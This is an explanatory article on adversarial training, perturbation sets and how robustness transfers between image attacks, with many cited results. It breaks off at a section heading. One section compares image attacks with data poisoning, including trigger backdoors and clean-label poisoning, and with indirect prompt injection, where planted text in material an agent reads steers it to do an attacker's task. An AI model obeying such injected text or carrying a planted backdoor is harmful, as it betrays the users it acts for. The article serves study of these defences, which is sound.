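# What adversarial training protects against: the perturbation set, and how far robustness carries between image attacks, data poisoning and prompt injection

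## How adversarial training works and what the perturbation set means

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning models harder to fool. During training, an algorithm attacks the model to find inputs that it gets wrong, and the training procedure adjusts the model until it handles those inputs correctly. Researchers developed the method mainly for image classifiers, which assign each picture to one class from a fixed list, and have since applied it to language models that read text from untrusted sources. How much the method protects a model depends on which attacks the algorithm could try. The perturbation set, conventionally written S, is the set of changes that the trainers assume an attacker can make. Training searches this set for the worst case.

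An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, where they looked for the smallest change to an image that would alter a network's answer. In *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, Biggio and Roli (2017) recount that the group had expected to see large changes to the background or the shape of the objects, but the changes were almost invisible. Random noise did far less damage, so the weakness lay in particular directions that an attacker has to search for.

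Security researchers had met the same problem earlier. Biggio and Roli date the first such attacks to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that spammers could get past simple filters by changing a few words without making the message hard to read. Dalvi's group also proposed retraining the filter on simulated attacks, which is the basic idea of adversarial training. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first appeared in 2013) gave a general method for computing how the classifier's output changes with each input feature and changing the input accordingly.

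Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that tiny changes to an image matter because their effects add up across pixels. Suppose a model multiplies each of n pixels by a weight and adds up the results, and an attacker moves every pixel by a small amount ε in whichever direction pushes the total toward the wrong answer. If the weights have average magnitude m, the total moves by ε·m·n. This effect grows with the number of pixels, even though no pixel changes by more than ε. A linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate got 99% wrong after Goodfellow and colleagues moved each pixel by a quarter of the brightness range.

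### The training objective

Ordinary training looks for model weights, θ, that make the average loss small. The loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that grows as the model's output on the input x departs from the correct label y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside this average:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over r ∈ S of L(θ, x + r, y) ]

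The inner part is an attack that finds, for each training example, the permitted change r that most increases the current model's loss. The outer part is training, which chooses weights that make this worst-case loss small. Problems of this min-max form go back to Abraham Wald's work on statistical decisions in the 1930s and 1940s. They are appealing because a small maximum loss over S guarantees that no change in S can produce a large loss on that example, whichever attack algorithm an opponent uses. The guarantee depends on finding the true maximum, which trainers can only approximate for a neural network.

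Earlier versions of adversarial training searched less thoroughly or needed more computation. Szegedy and colleagues mixed adversarial examples into the training data, but each one took a lot of computation to produce. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced that optimisation with a single step, the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. Training on an equal blend of clean and attacked digits cut one network's error rate on such attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%. As a control, they trained the same kind of network on random noise of the same size, and its error rate under attack stayed between 86% and 91%, so the gain came from searching for bad cases rather than from exposure to noise.

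### Measuring the size of a change

For images, S usually contains every change up to a certain size. The budget, ε, is the largest size allowed, so it has meaning only alongside a stated measure of size. For example, an image of three pixels might have brightness (0.5, 0.2, 0.8), on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. Change A, (−0.1, +0.1, −0.1), alters every pixel a little, while change B, (−0.25, 0, 0), darkens only the first.

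| Measure | How to compute it | Change A | Change B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | largest change to any single pixel | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| ℓ2 | square root of the sum of squared changes | 0.17 | 0.25 |
| ℓ1 | sum of the changes, ignoring sign | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Of A and B, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 allows only A, and an ℓ1 budget of 0.25 allows only B. Neither set contains the other, so a model could withstand every perturbation in one set and still fail on one in the other set.

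The measures also suit different attackers. *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (Demontis, Russu and colleagues, 2017) describes ℓ1 attacks as sparse, meaning that they change a few features strongly. They look like specks on a photograph, and they suit a spammer who wants to change as few words as possible. Attacks under ℓ2 spread small changes over many pixels and look more like a slight blur. Budgets in different measures can't be compared by their numbers. Each image in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, so a change within an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 can have an ℓ2 size of up to 8.4 and an ℓ1 size of up to 235. S can also contain changes that these measures describe badly, such as small rotations and shifts of the image.

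### One training step

Mądry and colleagues search S with projected gradient descent (PGD). A gradient lists how fast the loss changes as each number feeding into it changes. The attack uses the gradient with respect to the pixels, and the weight update then uses the gradient with respect to the weights. With an ℓ∞ budget, one training step runs as follows.

1. Take a batch of training images and add to each a random perturbation from S.
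2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Move each pixel by a fixed step α in the direction that increases the loss.
3. Project the result back into S. For an ℓ∞ budget this means clipping each pixel to within ε of its original value. With ε = 0.1 and α = 0.06, a pixel that starts at 0.50 and moves downward goes to 0.44 and then to 0.38, and the projection returns it to 0.40.
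4. Repeat the second and third steps a set number of times, holding the weights fixed.
5. Feed the attacked images to the model with their original, correct labels, and update the weights so that the loss on them falls.

Each update changes the model slightly, so the attack starts again from scratch on the next batch. For smooth functions, Danskin's theorem justifies the update by showing that the gradient at the worst perturbation gives a valid direction for reducing the worst-case loss. Neural networks do not quite meet the theorem's conditions, and PGD finds only an approximate worst case, but Mądry and colleagues still saw the loss on attacked examples fall steadily. They also restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images and, for each image, reached almost the same loss every time. They conjectured from this that other gradient-based attacks would do no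 better. The restarts are evidence about typical behaviour, so a rare, worse perturbation could still exist.

The quality of the search for perturbations matters as much as the perturbation set. Mądry and colleagues trained a large network in different ways on CIFAR10, a dataset of small colour images in ten classes, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8 on the 0–255 brightness scale. The entries are accuracies.

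| Training | Unaltered images | One-step attack | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| On one-step attacks | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| On PGD, 7 steps of size 2 | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The second and third networks were trained with the same S. The second learned to resist the weak attack used in its training but failed completely against a better search of the same set. Even the third network classified fewer than half the images correctly under attack, and it lost about eight points of accuracy on unaltered images. The method did much better on MNIST, with 89.3% accuracy against the strongest attack the group tried at a budget of 0.3.

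Accuracy under attack is closely related to the attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal, but converting between them depends on which images are counted. The PGD-trained CIFAR10 network misclassified 54.2% of attacked images, but it would have misclassified 12.7% without an attack. Among the images it classified correctly before the attack, the success rate is roughly 48%.

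### Changes outside the set

The training loss doesn't include changes outside S, so two models with the same worst-case loss inside S count as equally good during training, even if they behave differently outside it. A model may still resist a change it never trained on because of its architecture, its data or the features it learned. When training against one kind of attack also protects against another, this is called robustness transfer. The training objective doesn't measure transfer, so the only way to know whether it has happened is to test. Testers do this with a held-out attack family, a kind of attack that they use only for evaluation.

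Perturbations that are measured the same way but exceed the training limit also fall outside the set. The MNIST network was trained with ε = 0.3, and its accuracy fell sharply just above that value, while the CIFAR10 network's accuracy declined more smoothly. Mądry and colleagues suggest that the MNIST network had learned to apply brightness thresholds tuned to exactly 0.3.

Such side effects are harder to measure than they seem. When Mądry and colleagues attacked the same MNIST network with ℓ2 perturbations, it seemed to resist them up to a size of 4.5, large enough to confuse a person. A revised version of *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) withdrew that conclusion. The thresholds had probably flattened the gradient that PGD follows, so PGD missed adversarial inputs that existed. An attack that uses only the model's decisions succeeded with much smaller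 perturbations. The network still withstood ℓ2 attacks better than an ordinarily trained one, so some robustness did transfer.

A similar mistake had occurred in malware detection. Biggio and Roli describe a 2013 detector of malicious PDF files, by Šrndić and Laskov, that let through only 0.025% of the malicious files under the most aggressive evasion its makers could devise. Šrndić and Laskov credited the detector's complicated, nonlinear decision rule, but the evasion they had used was suited to linear classifiers. After Biggio and colleagues published their gradient-based attack, Šrndić and Laskov used it to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable too. Their first test used what is now called a static attack, which is fixed in advance without reference to the defence, whereas an adaptive attack is revised in response to it. A low success rate for a static attack is weak evidence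 of robustness, because a different attack might succeed.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, observe that defences built for one perturbation set typically offer no guarantee against another and sometimes make the model more vulnerable to it. They also prove that for some simple data, a model cannot be robust to both sets.

### A linear classifier as a worked case

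For a linear classifier, we can compute the worst case exactly and see how it depends on S. The classifier computes w·x + b, where w is a list of weights, w·x is the sum of each weight times its pixel, and b is a constant. It answers +1 if the result is positive and −1 if it is negative. If y is the correct answer, the margin y(w·x + b) is positive when the classifier is right.

Adding a perturbation r changes the margin by y(w·r). The attacker wants this as negative as possible within the budget, and the answer is

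worst-case margin = y(w·x + b) − ε · (dual norm of w)

The dual norm of w is the largest value of w·r when r has size at most 1. If the attacker's budget is in ℓ∞, the dual norm is the ℓ1 norm of the weights, and vice versa. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual. In *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024) show that for the usual classification losses the inner maximisation reduces to this one subtraction, so training needs no attack algorithm.

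The three-pixel image (0.5, 0.2, 0.8) used earlier has correct answer +1. With weights w = (4, −1, 1) and bias b = −1.8, its margin is 2.0 − 0.2 + 0.8 − 1.8 = 0.8.

With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, the dual norm is 4 + 1 + 1 = 6, so the worst-case margin is 0.8 − 0.1 × 6 = 0.2 and the classification stays correct. The worst perturbation is change A, which moves every pixel against its weight. With an ℓ1 budget of 0.25, the dual norm is the largest weight, 4, so the worst-case margin is 0.8 − 0.25 × 4 = −0.2 and the image is misclassified. The perturbation that does this is change B, which puts the whole budget on the pixel with the largest weight.

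A second classifier has weights (2, −2, 2) and b = −1.4. Its margin on the same image is also 0.8, and its weights also have an ℓ1 size of 6, so its worst-case margin under the ℓ∞ budget is again 0.2. On this image, adversarial training against ℓ∞ changes therefore favours neither classifier. But the second one's largest weight is only 2, so its worst-case margin under the ℓ1 budget is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. It resists every ℓ1 change within that budget, while the first does not. Whether ℓ∞ training produces something like the first classifier or the second depends on the other data and on chance in the optimisation.

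The same arithmetic links adversarial training to the older statistical practice of penalising large weights so that a model does not fit its data too closely. *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (2008) proves that, for a common family of linear classifiers and under mild conditions, such a penalty is equivalent to training against worst-case perturbations in the dual norm, with one budget shared across all the training examples. The ordinary ℓ2 penalty on the weights therefore corresponds to an attacker with an ℓ2 budget. *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) shows that when a straight boundary can separate the classes, the most robust linear classifier is the one with the smallest suitably scaled weights, and which classifier that is depends on the norm.

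Demontis and colleagues tested the prediction on real security data by training linear classifiers with different penalties on spam and on malicious PDF files, then letting a sparse attacker change more and more features. Accuracy fell most slowly for the classifier whose penalty was dual to the attacker's measure. That penalty keeps the largest weight small, which spreads the weights evenly. The PDF experiment also shows the limits of simple geometric sets. An attacker can easily add keywords to a PDF file but risks breaking it by removing them, so the realistic S contains only increases. A general score of how evenly a classifier spreads its weights, which allows for changes in both directions, was a misleading measure of some classifiers' security in that experiment.

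### Image attacks, poisoning and prompt injection side by side

A threat model states what the attacker can change, when, by how much, with what knowledge and to what end. Biggio and Roli organise it under goal, knowledge and capability, and recommend also testing against an attacker who knows everything about the system, because that gives the worst case. The perturbation set covers only the part about capability. In an image attack that part is simple to write down. The weights θ are fixed, and the attacker solves

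maximise over r ∈ S: L(θ, x + r, y)

which is exactly the inner half of the training objective. This is why adversarial training fits the problem so well: the defender rehearses the attacker's own calculation.

Data poisoning means altering the training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. The attacker picks a set of poisoned examples P from the alterations within reach, and the problem has two levels:

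maximise over P: the attacker's gain from θ(P), where θ(P) = the weights that the defender obtains by training on the clean data together with P

The attacker's problem includes the defender's whole training run, so to learn what a small change to P would do, the attacker must in principle retrain the model. Biggio and Roli explain that for simple models, the attacker can replace the inner training run with the equations that a fully trained model satisfies. This is impractical for deep networks, and they describe a method that instead traces the training procedure backwards.

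A poisoning attacker may want the model to make as many errors as possible on ordinary inputs, or may want a backdoor, which is misbehaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a sticker on a road sign. In clean-label poisoning, the altered training examples keep their correct labels, so a person checking the labels would find nothing wrong.

The adversarial training objective averages over pairs (x, y) from the training data and treats every y as correct. If a poisoned pair with a false label gets in, training will push the model to give that false label for x and for everything within ε of it. So the formula gives no reason to expect protection against poisoning, and some reason to worry about it.

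Prompt injection is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when it arrives in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and this form matters most for agents, models that use tools to act on a person's behalf. One can write it in the same style:

maximise over inserted text t: the probability that the model, while working on the user's task and reading material that contains t, carries out the attacker's task

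| | Image attack | Data poisoning | Indirect prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker changes | the pixels of an input | examples in the training data | text in material the model reads |
| When | after training | before or during training | after training, while the model works |
| What limits the attacker | a budget ε in a stated measure | how many examples the attacker can add or alter; sometimes a budget for each, or a rule that labels stay correct | where the attacker can place text; usually not what it contains |
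| What counts as success | a wrong class, or one the attacker chose | a model with more errors, or with a planted one | the model carries out the attacker's task |

Prompt injection differs most from the image problem in the limits placed on the attacker. In *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain why image researchers needed a limit. Replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog is not an attack, because the correct answer changes too, and keeping changes within a small ε is a rough way to keep the answer the same. Prompt injection has no natural ε, because an email can contain three paragraphs of hostile instructions without changing the user's request. Rando and colleagues doubt that anyone can construct a good bounded version for benchmarking. They add that robustness even to small ℓp changes in images remained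 largely unsolved after a decade of work.

Although language is open-ended, a successful attack can be relatively easy to define. If the attacker's task is to send an email, the tester can check whether the email was sent. Finding effective attacks is harder because text consists of discrete words, so the small steps of PGD have no direct equivalent. People wrote many of the effective attacks by hand. Rando and colleagues found that defenders who want to train against prompt injection have therefore mostly trained on known attacks. The effective perturbation set is then the attacks they collected, and no ε defines its boundary.

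## Image classifiers trained against one kind of change and tested on others, 2017–2019

A network that withstands small changes to pixel values may still fail when someone rotates or shifts the image. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, tested this on networks trained with PGD against ℓ∞ changes. They let the attacker rotate each image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to 3 pixels in each direction. A person would still recognise the picture, but its pixel values change a lot. When a white stroke on a black background moves by three pixels, many pixels go from 0 to 1, while the usual ℓ∞ budget for MNIST lets each pixel change by only 0.3.

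Such an attack has only three parameters (the angle, the horizontal shift and the vertical shift), so the attacker can try every combination on a grid. Engstrom and colleagues combined 31 angles, 5 horizontal shifts and 5 vertical shifts to make 775 versions of every image, and counted an image as correct only if the network classified all 775 correctly. The entries below are accuracies.

| Dataset and training | Unaltered images | One random rotation and shift | Worst of the grid |
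|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ | 98.7% | 88.0% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR10, ordinary | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR10, ℓ∞ | 80.2% | 58.3% | 6.0% |

On MNIST, the ℓ∞-trained network did far worse than the ordinary one because it was more vulnerable to shifts. When the attacker could only shift the image, accuracy was 89.8% for the ordinary network and 34.1% for the ℓ∞-trained one. Under rotation alone, the two were about equal. On CIFAR10, ℓ∞ training raised accuracy by three points, but the network still misclassified 94% of images. When Engstrom and colleagues trained networks on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts of each image, accuracy on the same grid rose to 97.3% on MNIST and 69.2% on CIFAR10.

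The measured effect of ℓ∞ training depended on how the attack searched for rotations and shifts. Engstrom and colleagues also ran a gradient attack that adjusted the angle and shifts over 200 steps. On MNIST, accuracy under this attack was 79.8% for the ordinary network and 81.2% for the ℓ∞-trained one, so this test alone would have missed the harm that the grid search found. On CIFAR10, the figures were 62.7% and 33.2%, which suggests serious harm from ℓ∞ training, although the grid search showed a slight gain. Gradient methods get stuck because the loss, plotted against angle and shift, has many low peaks and flat stretches. PGD had worked well for small pixel changes, but it was unreliable for measuring robustness to rotations and shifts.

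### Thirty-two attacks on the same kind of network

Engstrom and colleagues tested rotations and shifts, one alternative to ℓ∞ changes, at a single set of limits. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) made a broader comparison, with five types of attack at six or seven budgets each, for 32 attacks in all. It used ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image network, and photographs from 100 classes of ImageNet, a large image collection. Kang, Sun and colleagues trained separate networks against each type of attack at a range of budgets, then tested every network on all 32 attacks.

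Three of the types were ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 changes. The fourth altered the numbers that JPEG uses to encode an image, with a limit on the change to each number. The fifth, elastic distortion, warped the image by giving each pixel the value of a nearby point. The attack smoothed the displacements so that neighbouring pixels moved together. The limit on displacement, applied before smoothing, ranged from 0.25 to 16 pixels.

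Elastic training transferred poorly, leaving networks more accurate against elastic attacks than against the other types. Training with an elastic budget of 4 or more generally raised accuracy against elastic attacks of that strength and lowered it against all the other attacks. Kang and colleagues were not sure that their search had found the worst elastic distortions, even with three times as many training steps as they used for the other attacks. Their results may therefore overstate the networks' resistance to elastic distortion, but this doesn't affect the drops in accuracy they measured against the other attacks.

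Robustness transferred better between other pairs of attack types. Compared with ℓ∞ training, ℓ2 training gave slightly lower accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks and higher accuracy against all the other attacks tested. Most researchers trained and tested with ℓ∞, but this result held across the useful range of training budgets, which is some evidence that ℓ2 was the better choice for a team unsure what attack to expect.

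### Why one budget is not enough

Kang and colleagues recommend testing every type of attack over a range of budgets, for two reasons. Budgets for different types of attack aren't numerically comparable, so a network may do worse on the elastic attack only because the tester chose a stronger version of it. Robustness may also carry over to weak versions of an attack but not to strong ones, so a test at a single budget could suggest either that it carries over or that it doesn't.

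To show how easily this happens, they left out some of their own results, namely the small budgets for ℓ1, elastic and JPEG attacks and the large budgets for ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attacks. In the remaining data, ℓ1 attacks seemed stronger than ℓ∞, ℓ2 and JPEG attacks, and training against other types seemed to give almost no protection from elastic distortion. Both impressions are contradicted by the full results, where training against the other types did protect against weak elastic distortion.

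Testing only small distortions can overstate how far robustness transfers. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, a second paper by Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), describes an ℓ2-trained network that seems to defend well against small elastic distortions. As the distortions grow, its accuracy falls and the apparent transfer disappears.

The first paper sets its range of budgets by what adversarial training can achieve. At the smallest budget, a network trained against the attack should be about as accurate under that attack as an ordinary network is on unaltered images. At the largest, the attack should either substantially reduce even a trained network's accuracy or confuse people. Kang and colleagues drew only conclusions that would hold if the budgets were spaced differently. The elastic result qualifies because accuracy rose for strong elastic attacks and fell for the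 rest, and changing the spacing would not reverse either change.

The second paper turned this approach into a score. For each attack, the testers add up a network's accuracies at six budgets, divide by the sum of the best accuracies that networks trained against that attack achieved at those budgets, and multiply by 100. A score of 100 means the network did as well overall as the best networks trained against that attack. The last column below gives the average score for six attacks kept out of training: ℓ1, elastic, JPEG, and simulated fog, snow and Gabor noise (a pattern of overlaid stripes).

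| ℓ∞ budget in training (0–255 scale) | Accuracy on unaltered images | ℓ∞ score | Average score on six unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 86.2% | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Robustness carried over at first, and training with a budget of 4 tripled the score on unseen attacks. Beyond a budget of 8, the ℓ∞ score kept rising for a while as the score on unseen attacks fell, so testing only with ℓ∞ attacks would have favored networks that were weaker against other attacks. Lower accuracy on unaltered images explains only part of the fall. Between budgets of 4 and 32, that accuracy fell by about a sixth and the score on unseen attacks by a quarter. ℓ2 training reached a higher peak of 50.7 on the unseen attacks, with gains on all of them except fog.

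A 2023 revision of the second paper, by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, used a harder set of eight attacks and all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Average accuracy under these attacks was 1.6% for an ordinary ResNet-50, 10.0% after ℓ∞ training and 13.9% after ℓ2 training. The gains varied widely by attack. ℓ∞ training raised accuracy from 6.3% to 23.9% against an overlaid wood-grain pattern, but only from 0.9% to 1.2% against Gabor noise. Some newer networks had higher averages without adversarial training. ConvNeXt-V2-large averaged 19.2% despite scoring 0.0% under an ℓ∞ attack, so low accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks need not mean low accuracy under others. It was also a larger model trained on more data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training.

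### Data that force a choice

These experiments do not explain why protecting against one attack can reduce protection against another. The network might have too little capacity, or the training might be poor. Tramèr and Boneh showed that the conflict can also come from the data. They call two perturbation sets mutually exclusive when robustness to one implies vulnerability to the other. For a task with two equally common classes, this means that no classifier can have an average error rate across the two attacks below 1/2, the rate of a classifier that always gives the same answer.

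Their proof uses artificial data, which they took from earlier work by Tsipras and colleagues. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature and d weak ones:

- The strong feature, x₀, equals y with probability p₀ and −y otherwise.
- The weak features, x₁ to x_d, are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean ηy and standard deviation 1.

Because η is small, a single weak feature gives little information about the label, but the sum of all d weak features gives a lot. The sum has a mean of dηy and a standard deviation of only √d, because the random parts largely cancel. Tramèr and Boneh set η = α/√d for a constant α, which keeps the sum equally informative as d grows.

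By Theorem 1, any classifier on these data has an average error rate of at least 1/2 across two attackers, an ℓ∞ attacker with budget 2η and an ℓ1 attacker with budget 2. The two perturbation sets are therefore mutually exclusive, meaning that no classifier can have a low error rate under both.

### A worked example with 100 weak features

When d = 100 and η = 0.2, α = 2. If the true label is +1, the sum of the weak features has a mean of 100 × 0.2 = 20 and a standard deviation of √100 = 10. A classifier that answers with the sign of the sum is right whenever the sum is above zero. Zero is two standard deviations below the mean, so the classifier is right 97.7% of the time. If the strong feature is also right with probability p₀ = 0.977, then without an attack a classifier can do equally well using either the strong feature or the sum of the weak ones.

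The ℓ∞ attacker may change every feature by up to 0.4. Lowering each weak feature by that amount takes its mean from 0.2 to −0.2, so the mean of the sum falls from 20 to −20 and the classifier that uses the sum is right only 2.3% of the time. The attacker can lower the strong feature from 1 to no less than 0.6, which doesn't change its sign, so the classifier that uses it remains 97.7% accurate.

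The ℓ1 attacker can change the features by a total of 2. Using all of it on the strong feature turns +1 into −1. The attacker does this wherever the strong feature was right and leaves the other inputs alone, so the classifier that uses the strong feature is always wrong. However the attacker spreads the same total over the weak features, their sum falls by only 2. Its mean is then 18, or 1.8 standard deviations above zero, and the classifier that uses the sum is still right 96.4% of the time.

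| What the classifier uses | No attack | ℓ∞ change of 0.4 | ℓ1 change of 2 | Average under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature | 97.7% | 97.7% | 0.0% | 48.9% |
| Sum of weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% | 96.4% | 49.3% |
| Both, weighted for best accuracy without an attack | 99.5% | 7.4% | 84.1% | 45.7% |

The third classifier weights each feature by the strength of its evidence and outputs the sign of 3.76·x₀ + 0.4·(sum of the weak features). It has the best possible accuracy on unaltered data but the lowest average accuracy under attack of the three, because it uses both kinds of feature and each attacker can exploit one of them.

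These three rules obey the theorem's limit of 50%, but the theorem covers every rule, however complicated. The proof compares two situations. In one, the true label is +1 and the ℓ∞ attacker has reversed the weak features, so the strong feature indicates +1 and the weak ones indicate −1. In the other, the true label is −1 and the ℓ1 attacker has reversed the strong feature. Here too the strong feature indicates +1 and the weak ones −1. The attacked inputs follow exactly the same distribution in both situations, so nothing in them reveals which attack took place. If a classifier answers +1 on a share q of these inputs, it is right on a share q in the first situation and 1 − q in the second. The same reasoning applies with all the signs exchanged. Adding the cases gives

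accuracy under this ℓ∞ attack + accuracy under this ℓ1 attack = 1

The average error is therefore exactly 1/2 for these two attacks. An attacker who picks the worst permitted change for each input causes at least as much error, which gives the theorem's bound of "at least 1/2".

### Rotations and shifts in the same model

Tramèr and Boneh's Theorem 2 deals with the pair that Engstrom and colleagues had tested. The features now lie on a two-dimensional grid, like pixels. All the weak features have the same distribution, so a rotation or shift can do harm only by moving the strong feature. The theorem lets the attacker move it to any of N positions. Shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction, for example, give 7 × 7 = 49 positions. The strong feature also has random noise with a standard deviation of 1/α, because a classifier could recognise it in any position if it were always exactly +1 or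 −1.

A classifier can resist rotations and shifts by ignoring the N positions and adding up the weak features elsewhere, but an ℓ∞ change of 2η then defeats it. A classifier that relies on the strong feature resists the ℓ∞ change, but a rotation or shift can move that feature away. By Theorem 2, every classifier's average error across the two attacks is at least 1/2 minus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. Tramèr and Boneh therefore call these perturbation sets nearly mutually exclusive.

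The proof relies on a strong feature being hard to pick out among many weak ones. Suppose the label is +1 and α = 2, so that the strong feature is usually between 0.5 and 1.5. Weak features have a standard deviation of 1, so many of them fall in that range by chance, and the strong feature does not stand out once it is placed among them. Some of the weak features nearby also have values close to −1, which is what the strong feature would look like if the label were −1. The attacker moves one of those into the strong feature's usual place, and the result looks almost like an input whose strong feature has been reversed. The rest of the argument follows the first proof, because an ℓ∞ attack on inputs of the opposite label produces nearly the same distribution. Moving the features leaves slight statistical traces, but these fade as N grows.

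Tramèr and Boneh quantify the conflict for N = 49, α = 2 and at least 200 weak features. One classifier has an error rate of at most 8% under the ℓ∞ attack, and a different one has an error rate of at most 5% under rotations and shifts. They estimate numerically that any single classifier's error rate, averaged over the two attacks, is at least about 42.5%.

### How far the theorems apply to real images

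The theorems prove that a conflict exists for one simple distribution. Real photographs don't divide neatly into one strong feature and many weak ones. Tramèr and Boneh say that such results do not necessarily mean that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. They suggest that networks may be vulnerable because they pick up superficial patterns that resemble the artificial features in that distribution.

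In their own experiments, the size of the conflict depended on the dataset. They trained networks against one set at a time. The ℓ∞ and ℓ1 budgets were 0.3 and 10 on MNIST, and 4/255 and 2000/255 on CIFAR10. The entries are accuracies under the strongest combination of attacks they tried.

| Dataset and training | Under ℓ∞ attack | Under ℓ1 attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 0.0% | 12.4% |
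| MNIST, ℓ∞ | 91.1% | 12.1% |
| MNIST, ℓ1 | 0.0% | 78.5% |
| CIFAR10, ordinary | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR10, ℓ∞ | 71.0% | 16.4% |
| CIFAR10, ℓ1 | 53.4% | 66.2% |

The MNIST rows are close to what the theorem describes, with strong protection against one attack and no gain against the other. On CIFAR10, robustness transferred in both directions, but far more from ℓ1 to ℓ∞ than from ℓ∞ to ℓ1. An ℓ1-trained network still classified 53.4% of images correctly under ℓ∞ attack, so the two kinds of robustness are far from mutually exclusive at these budgets. Training on several perturbation sets at once can also produce networks that partly resist each of them.

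Theorem 1 also depends on the budget. It requires an ℓ∞ budget of 2η because that is exactly enough to reverse the weak features. For a budget of 1.5η and at least 200 weak features, Tramèr and Boneh construct a classifier that gets at least 65% of inputs right even when the attacker can choose, for each input, between that ℓ∞ change and an ℓ1 change of 3. The classifier uses only the sign of the strong feature, which limits the damage from a large change to that feature.

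The evidence that ℓ∞ training makes networks more vulnerable to rotations and shifts is weaker than the MNIST result of Engstrom and colleagues suggests. Tramèr and Boneh's ordinary MNIST network already scored 0.0% under this attack, so ℓ∞ training could not have made it worse. The fall from 26.0% to 1.2% that Engstrom and colleagues found may therefore depend on the particular networks compared. The evidence that ℓ∞ training gives little protection against rotations and shifts is stronger, because both groups found almost none on MNIST and very little on CIFAR10. Training on rotations and shifts also failed to protect against ℓ∞ changes, since Tramèr and Boneh's MNIST network trained this way scored 94.6% against rotations and shifts but 0.0% against ℓ∞ changes.

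Later experiments found a more gradual conflict between robustness to ℓ∞ changes and robustness to rotations and shifts. In *Can we have it all?* (2021), Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues measured how often a network's answer stayed the same under random rotations and shifts, which is closer to ordinary use than a search for the worst combination. On MNIST, CIFAR10, CIFAR100 (a version of CIFAR10 with 100 classes) and a reduced version of ImageNet, training with larger ℓ∞ budgets made networks less stable under rotations and shifts, and training with wider rotations and shifts made them easier to fool with ℓ∞ changes. The paper also proves a trade-off, again for a simple artificial distribution.

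When Kamath and colleagues trained a network first for one kind of robustness and then for the other, it lost much of what it had learned in the first stage. They got a better balance by applying both changes to the same images and gradually making the changes harder, so the order and pace of training account for part of the conflict between the two kinds of robustness seen in practice.

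## Training image classifiers against wider sets of changes, 2019–2026

If training against one kind of change leaves a network vulnerable to another, the trainers can include both kinds in the perturbation set. Training then searches the union of the two sets, and the attacker may pick a different kind of change for each image. Training a separate network against each kind and combining the two would not be enough because, as Tramèr and Boneh point out, the ensemble may be robust to neither.

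In 2019, Tramèr and Boneh proposed two ways to train a single network on several attacks, both of which run every attack on every training image. "Max" training updates the network on whichever attacked version gives the highest loss, while "avg" training uses all the versions and minimises their average loss. If an ℓ∞ attack on an image gives a loss of 2.0 and a rotation gives 0.5, max training uses only the ℓ∞ version, and avg training tries to lower the average of 1.25. Max training suits defence against an attacker who always picks the most damaging attack. With either method, the computation needed to generate attacks grows in proportion to the number of attacks.

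The table compares max training with networks trained on one attack each. The middle column gives the lower of those networks' accuracies against their own attacks, which is the most that a single network of the same quality could achieve against both.

| Dataset and attacks | Weaker specialist | One network with max training, either attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ℓ∞ and rotations with shifts | 91.4% | 83.8% |
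| CIFAR10, ℓ∞ and rotations with shifts | 71.0% | 65.7% |
| CIFAR10, ℓ∞ and ℓ1 | 66.2% | 61.1% |

Training against both attacks usually added 5–10 points of error, but each network still did far better against the pair than one trained only against ℓ∞ attacks, which scored 0.2%, 8.7% and 16.4% in the three cases. The CIFAR10 networks fitted their training images perfectly, so their remaining errors came from failing to generalise to new images. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks may have memorised more because they learned no features robust to both attacks.

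### Gradient masking

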